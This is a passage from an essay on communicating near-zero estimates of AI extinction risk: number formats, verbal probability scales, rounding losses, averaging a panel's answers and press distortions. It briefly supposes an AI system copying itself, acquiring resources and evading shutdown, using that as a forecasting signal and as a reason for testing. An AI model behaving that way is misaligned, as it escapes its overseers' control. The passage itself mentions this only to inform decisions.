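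The 1% is as much a guess as the risk itself. If the programme would remove only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even point is 1 in 8,000. If its discoveries mainly helped companies build dangerous systems sooner, it wouldn't be worth funding at all. Marta and Joel might therefore learn more by discussing what the programme would achieve than by arguing about the size of the risk.

Marta and Joel should also check whether a published figure for a programme's effect is a share of the risk or an absolute reduction. *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, gives what it calls a conservative estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. For Marta, that absolute reduction is 1% of the risk, as in the example. Joel can't use the figure because it is larger than the entire risk he believes in.

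## How should a near-zero estimate be stated to others?

An official might ask Marta and Joel whether to fund the research programme that breaks even at a risk of 1 in 80,000. If both say "basically zero", the official will think they agree, although Marta's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would justify funding it and Joel's estimate of 1 in 10 million wouldn't. They need to give numbers, and how they write those numbers affects how large the risk seems and how easily people misread the estimates.

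### Percentages, ratios and comparisons

Very small percentages need several zeros, which are easy to miscount. In a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), British officials say that one reason to leave a risk out of their national assessment is that its worst-case scenario has "less than a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.00001 %)" of happening within one to two years. But 0.00001% is 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times smaller than 1 in 100,000. Someone using the ratio would leave out a one in a million risk that someone using the percentage would keep. Readers can spot the mistake because the officials wrote the number both ways.

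The public also finds small percentages harder to understand. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, showed British adults a risk of dying from the disease, then asked them to report it as a percentage and as a number of deaths per 10,000 people. The odds of getting the percentage right were about three times as high for a 2% risk as for a 0.01% risk. The size of the risk made no clear difference to whether people got the number of deaths right.

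Writing "1 in 10 million" avoids the decimal zeros but tends to make a risk feel larger. In seven experiments, Pighin and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X effect on the subjective assessment of medical probabilities*, found that 1 in 200 seems bigger than the equivalent 5 in 1,000. *1-in-X bias* reports five further experiments with 975 people, in which "1 in X" ratios also led to larger overestimates of the true risk and affected health decisions. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people can picture such ratios more easily, which may partly explain the effect.

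Pighin and colleagues (2023) note that the size of the effect varies between experiments and that some replications found no significant difference. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises an earlier review with the opposite result, in which a ratio written with small numbers, such as 1 in 10, seemed less likely than the same ratio written with larger ones.

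Freeman and colleagues tested risks closer to zero. Participants rated five COVID-19 risks on a scale from "very low risk" to "very high risk", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 100. For risks of 1% to 20%, the average rating was about 30 points higher when people saw "1 in x" than when they saw a percentage. Ratings for "x in 100" and "x in 1,000" were in between. The format had the smallest effect at 0.1%, the lowest risk tested. It may matter even less at 1 in 10 million, where most people might choose "very low" whatever the format, but nobody in these experiments rated a risk that small.

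These findings suggest that a probability may sound largest to an audience when it is stated as "1 in X", even though people in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave far lower estimates when they had to answer in that form.

Two "1 in N" figures are also awkward to compare, because a larger N means a smaller risk. The difference is obvious with a fixed denominator: Marta's estimate is 10,000 in 10 million and Joel's is 1 in 10 million. The review of healthcare communication found that people compare risks more easily when the denominator stays the same, and that they understand denominators such as 100 or 1,000 better than others.

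But a frequency has to refer to a group of cases. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends statements such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which name the group and the period. There is only one humanity, so Marta would have to talk about 10,000 out of 10 million imaginary worlds like ours. Some listeners might then think someone had simulated those worlds and counted the extinctions.

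Powers of ten are compact and show at once that Marta's 10⁻³ and Joel's 10⁻⁷ are four orders of magnitude apart. They suit technical readers, but others may think the two estimates differ only by a factor of about two, or that Joel's risk is higher because 7 is bigger than 3. Copying text also tends to remove the superscript formatting, which turns 10⁻⁷ into "10-7".

Speakers can make the same probability sound large or small by comparing it with something familiar. Marta's 1 in 1,000 is about the chance of ten heads in a row, which sounds remote, but it is also 300 times an average person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Freeman and colleagues concluded that telling people the likelihood of other risks they face was less helpful than describing people whose risk from COVID-19 was higher or lower. Marta could similarly give her own estimates for extinction from nuclear war and from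 an engineered pandemic over the same fifty years, so that her listeners can compare risks of the same outcome.

Joel might prefer an upper bound, such as "below 1 in 10,000". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* warns that people who read a message such as "more than X" tend to infer extreme values. If "below" works the same way, some listeners will assume Joel means one in a billion. An analyst collecting estimates may instead record 1 in 10,000 as Joel's answer. Joel can prevent both mistakes by also giving a central figure or saying that he doesn't know how far below the bound the risk is.

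He could also say there is a 99.99999% chance that AGI won't cause extinction. In Freeman and colleagues' study, people who saw the chance of surviving on a scale thought death was less likely, and reported the frequency they had seen less accurately, than people who read the chance of dying in plain text. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) suggests giving both the chance that an outcome happens and the chance that it doesn't. It was written for scientists at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), who have to describe uncertain findings to governments.

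Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages and adding the expected number per 10,000 people for balance. That works for estimates down to about 0.01%. Joel's estimate would come to a thousandth of a case per 10,000, so he would do better to lead with "1 in 10 million" and put the percentage in brackets. Using two forms could also help readers catch a miscounted zero.

### What official words for low probabilities cover

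Many organisations describe probabilities in words and publish a scale that gives each phrase a numerical range. These scales usually have five to nine steps, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a "probability yardstick" for British analysts, and Mastrandrea and colleagues' note contains the IPCC's scale.

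| Scale | Words for the lowest category | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | "Almost no chance" or "remote" | 1% to 5% |
| UK intelligence (probability yardstick) | "Remote chance" | Above 0% to about 5% |
| IPCC | "Exceptionally unlikely" | 0% to 1% |

On all three scales, an analyst would use the same words for a risk of 1% and a risk of one in a billion, although the first is 10 million times the second. The American scale's ranges start at 1%, so an analyst who has to use it for a risk of one in a billion can only pick the lowest phrase, and a reader who looks that phrase up will conclude that the risk is at least 1%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so one in a billion is also "very unlikely" (0% to 10%) and "unlikely" (0% to 33%).

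The British guidance explains that analysts use words because numbers would make most of their judgements look too precise. That concern is sensible when the choice is between 55% and 60%, but for near-zero estimates the words hide differences of several orders of magnitude, far more than the imprecision they are meant to express. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer an explicit range of probabilities to the scale's terms when there is enough information to give one.

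Readers also differ widely in how they understand such words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople respond to words for medical risks. The European Commission's rules for medicine leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects with a chance between 0.01% and 0.1%. Readers took "rare" to mean about 10% on average, at least a hundred times too high, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 80%.

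Part of this may come from how the researchers asked. In one study, women had to choose from fixed options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". Even so, a forecaster who calls extinction "a rare possibility" can't know whether her listeners are thinking of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Researchers recorded the preferences of 12 groups, and in 10 of them most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

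Publishing a scale does little good if readers have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, the answers overlapped with the official range by 32% for people who saw only the words, 39% for those who could click on a link to the scale, and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets after the words. Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked on it.

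When Wintle and colleagues asked about the phrases without context, people put "almost no chance" higher than the official range. The researchers suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, such as 0% to 1%. Even that range would be too wide for near-zero estimates, because Marta's and Joel's estimates would both fall within it.

### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells this story, then measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when broad categories replace their numbers.

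"The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment" used 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project. The study rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the Brier scores.

| Categories | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, with the official US ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
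| Seven of equal size | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three (low, medium and high) | 12% | 236% |
| Two (likely and unlikely) | 31% | 562% |

Some of the superforecasters' average losses are large because of a few questions. With seven equal categories, for example, their median loss was 10%. But rounding made their scores worse in every row, and by more than it did everyone else's, because their forecasts contained more accurate detail that rounding removed.

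The lowest of the seven equal categories, from 0% to 14%, is the closest to the present question. Rounding the forecasts in this category made the superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median, and with the logarithmic score it improved both. So the superforecasters' low numbers contained information that rounding removed, while many other forecasters' low numbers were too extreme.

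Friedman and colleagues' results don't show that anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10 million. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before each question closed, and the researchers had no data on periods of several years. To calculate logarithmic scores, they replaced every 0% forecast with 1%. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, each about nine percentage points wide, so every near-zero estimate would fall into the lowest.

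Brier scores also barely change with differences this close to zero. If an analyst rounds both Marta's and Joel's estimates to 3%, the middle of the lowest official US category, she multiplies Marta's by 30 and Joel's by 300,000, but each score gets worse by only about 0.0009 if extinction doesn't happen. The reason to report the two estimates as different numbers is that people use them in decisions like the official's.

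### Reporting a group's estimates

Averaging can reduce a group's answers to one number, but the type of average can determine whether the group sounds worried. The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave these probabilities of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070: >77%, 65%, 30%, 12%, 9%, 3.5%, 2%, 2%, 0.5%, 0.4%, <0.001% and 0.00002%.

| Summary | All twelve | Without the lowest answer |
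|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17% | 18% |
| Median | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 3.4% |

To get the last row, an analyst converts each probability p into odds in favour, p / (1 − p). She multiplies the twelve odds together, takes the twelfth root, and converts the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. Forecasters sometimes prefer this method because differences between small answers hardly affect the arithmetic mean. Changing Thorstad's answer from 1% to one in a trillion would move that mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

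The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a single answer near zero can lower it sharply. Thorstad was one of twelve people in the group, and leaving out his answer raises the mean from 1.3% to 3.4%. If he had answered exactly zero, the product of the odds, and therefore the group's estimate, would have been zero, even though four members answered 12% or more.

Replacing the zero with a small number, as Freitas-Groff did with his zeros, would make the result depend on the number chosen. One in a million would give 1.5%, one in a billion 0.8% and one in a quadrillion 0.26%, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them. An answer such as "less than 0.001%" causes a milder version of the same problem, because the reviewer may have meant something far lower.

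It is better to publish the individual answers, without names if necessary. If there are too many, a count for each range will do. Four of the reviewers gave 10% or more, four gave between 1% and 10%, and two gave between 0.1% and 1%. None gave between 0.001% and 0.1%, two gave less than 0.001%, and none answered zero. These counts take little more space than an average, and they show the gap between 0.001% and 0.1%, which none of the averages reveals.

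If the report also includes an average, it should explain why. The median describes a typical reviewer, while the mean is the right credence for a reader who thinks each of the twelve is equally likely to have the right probability. The analyst should count exact zeros separately and ask the people who gave them whether they meant "impossible" or had rounded down. She should also state how she treated answers such as "less than 0.001%" and how many people declined to answer.

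If a group has to agree on a joint figure, each member should first write down a private estimate. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The group can also publish how far apart the private estimates were before discussion.

### What happened to "more than 10%"

The September 2026 press coverage of Evan Hubinger's estimate, ">10% within the next decade", shows how quickly an estimate loses its details. His estimate is high, but a near-zero one could lose the same details.

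Axios reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase describes Hubinger's estimate, but it also describes Joel's estimate of 1 in 10 million, which is at most a millionth as large. A reader who saw only the Axios sentence couldn't tell whether the researchers were alarmed or were just refusing to rule anything out.

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the number and the time period. But taken literally, its headline gives the chance that AI *could* kill everyone, which is at least as high as the chance that it will. The subheading added that the figure was slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the American football playoffs. This helps readers picture the number, but it may also suggest that the two estimates have a similar basis, even though forecasters can check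 only the playoff odds against many past seasons.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's words in full and then described them as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". This shortened the period from a decade to less than half that. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over the decade would be about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if Hubinger expected most of the danger later.

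Shendruk's main complaint is that such a figure is "a hunch with a percent sign", which readers trust because of who said it. The two sentences she quotes do give a number without any reasons. A short account of how Hubinger reached the number and what would change his mind would have helped readers judge it. They could still have called it a hunch, but they could have assessed his reasoning as well as his job title.

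Her article also has a table of five well-known people's p(doom), from ">0%" for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to ">95%" for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The table has no column for the outcome or the date, so if Joel's figure were added, it would appear without either. Since journalists often quote only a sentence or two, he should put the outcome, the end date and his main reason as close to the number as he can.

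### What a usable statement contains

A listener can use a near-zero estimate if the statement includes:

- the outcome, including which routes to it count;
- the period, with an end date;
- any conditions, especially whether the figure assumes that AGI arrives;
- a central figure in two formats;
- an upper bound that allows for a mistake in the argument;
- the method, in a sentence or two;
- what would change the estimate, and by how much.

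ODNI already requires some of this from intelligence analysts, who must explain the basis for their uncertainty and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgement. It also asks them to say how a new judgement differs from earlier ones, which would help anyone following a forecaster's estimates over several years.

The central figure should be the speaker's actual credence, so it must already include the chance that the argument is wrong. The upper bound shows how high the figure would go on less favourable assumptions that the speaker still takes seriously. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding the system, so the bound should probably be higher than feels natural.

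Suppose Joel has said "basically zero" and the official asks him to explain. He goes back to Thorstad's six-step chain and makes the correction for model error. He could then write:

> I put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by the end of 2076 at about 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). By extinction I mean that fewer than 5,000 people survive. I include misuse and wars that AGI brings about, but not futures in which people lose control but survive. The figure allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives. I multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got about 1 in 4.5 million. I then allowed a 1% chance that this argument is badly wrong or misses an important route, in which case I would put the risk at 1%. Nearly all of my estimate comes from that allowance. If the chance of such a mistake were 10%, my figure would be 1 in 1,000, which I treat as my upper bound. I have given no separate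 weight to other people's much higher estimates. I see a 5% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test. If that happens, I will raise my estimate to 1 in 1,000. If it doesn't, I will lower it to about 1 in 19,000.

The last two figures, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the first. A 5% chance of moving to 0.1% and a 95% chance of moving to about 0.0053% average to his present estimate of 0.01%. If he had planned to raise his estimate in one case and leave it unchanged in the other, his present estimate would have been too low.

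Writing the statement has also changed Joel's advice, because his estimate has risen from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 10,000, which is above the programme's break-even point of 1 in 80,000. The official can see that the new estimate depends on two guesses, the 1% chance that Joel's argument is mistaken and the 1% risk if it is, and can ask him to defend them. If there is room for only one sentence, Joel could say, "I put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 by the end of 2076, mostly because my argument for a much lower number could be wrong."

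He might add that he has low confidence in the figure. British analysts rate their confidence in an estimate as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability, to show how sound the estimate's basis is and how easily it could change. A low rating doesn't make the risk lower or higher. Because people confuse confidence levels with probabilities, ODNI tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence.

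### Declining to give a number

Some people should give no number. A person who can't say whether the risk is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion would have to invent a figure, and other people would then quote it, average it and perhaps base policy on it. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number for much the same reason. The IPCC's guidance, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, partly supports them. When the processes behind a quantity are poorly understood or can't be measured, they tell scientists to describe the evidence and the level of agreement, and to explain what the result depends on, without assigning even a level of confidence.

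The drawback of declining to give a number is that listeners will supply their own. If a sceptic says only that extinction is "very unlikely", one listener may think of 5% and another of one in a million. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that people may each use such words fairly consistently and still mean quite different things by them. Someone who declines to give a number should therefore avoid words that sound like an estimate, including "basically zero". Mastrandrea and colleagues have a similar rule against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

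There may be a middle course. If a person knows the order of magnitude but nothing finer, "somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000" is honest and still useful to the official. If she has only an upper bound, she can give that and say what it is based on. If she has neither, she can describe her reasons and what they mean for the decision:

> I don't give a probability, because experts disagree and I know of no way to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion here. I doubt that an AI system could reach people in every remote place, and I expect governments to react to smaller disasters first. I would still pay for independent tests of whether AI systems can evade shutdown, because they are cheap and would be useful even if extinction were impossible. I would oppose a ban on current evidence, but I would reconsider if those tests showed that a system could evade shutdown and its developers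 released it anyway.

The official can't put this into a break-even calculation, but can see which measures the speaker supports and which of her beliefs to question.
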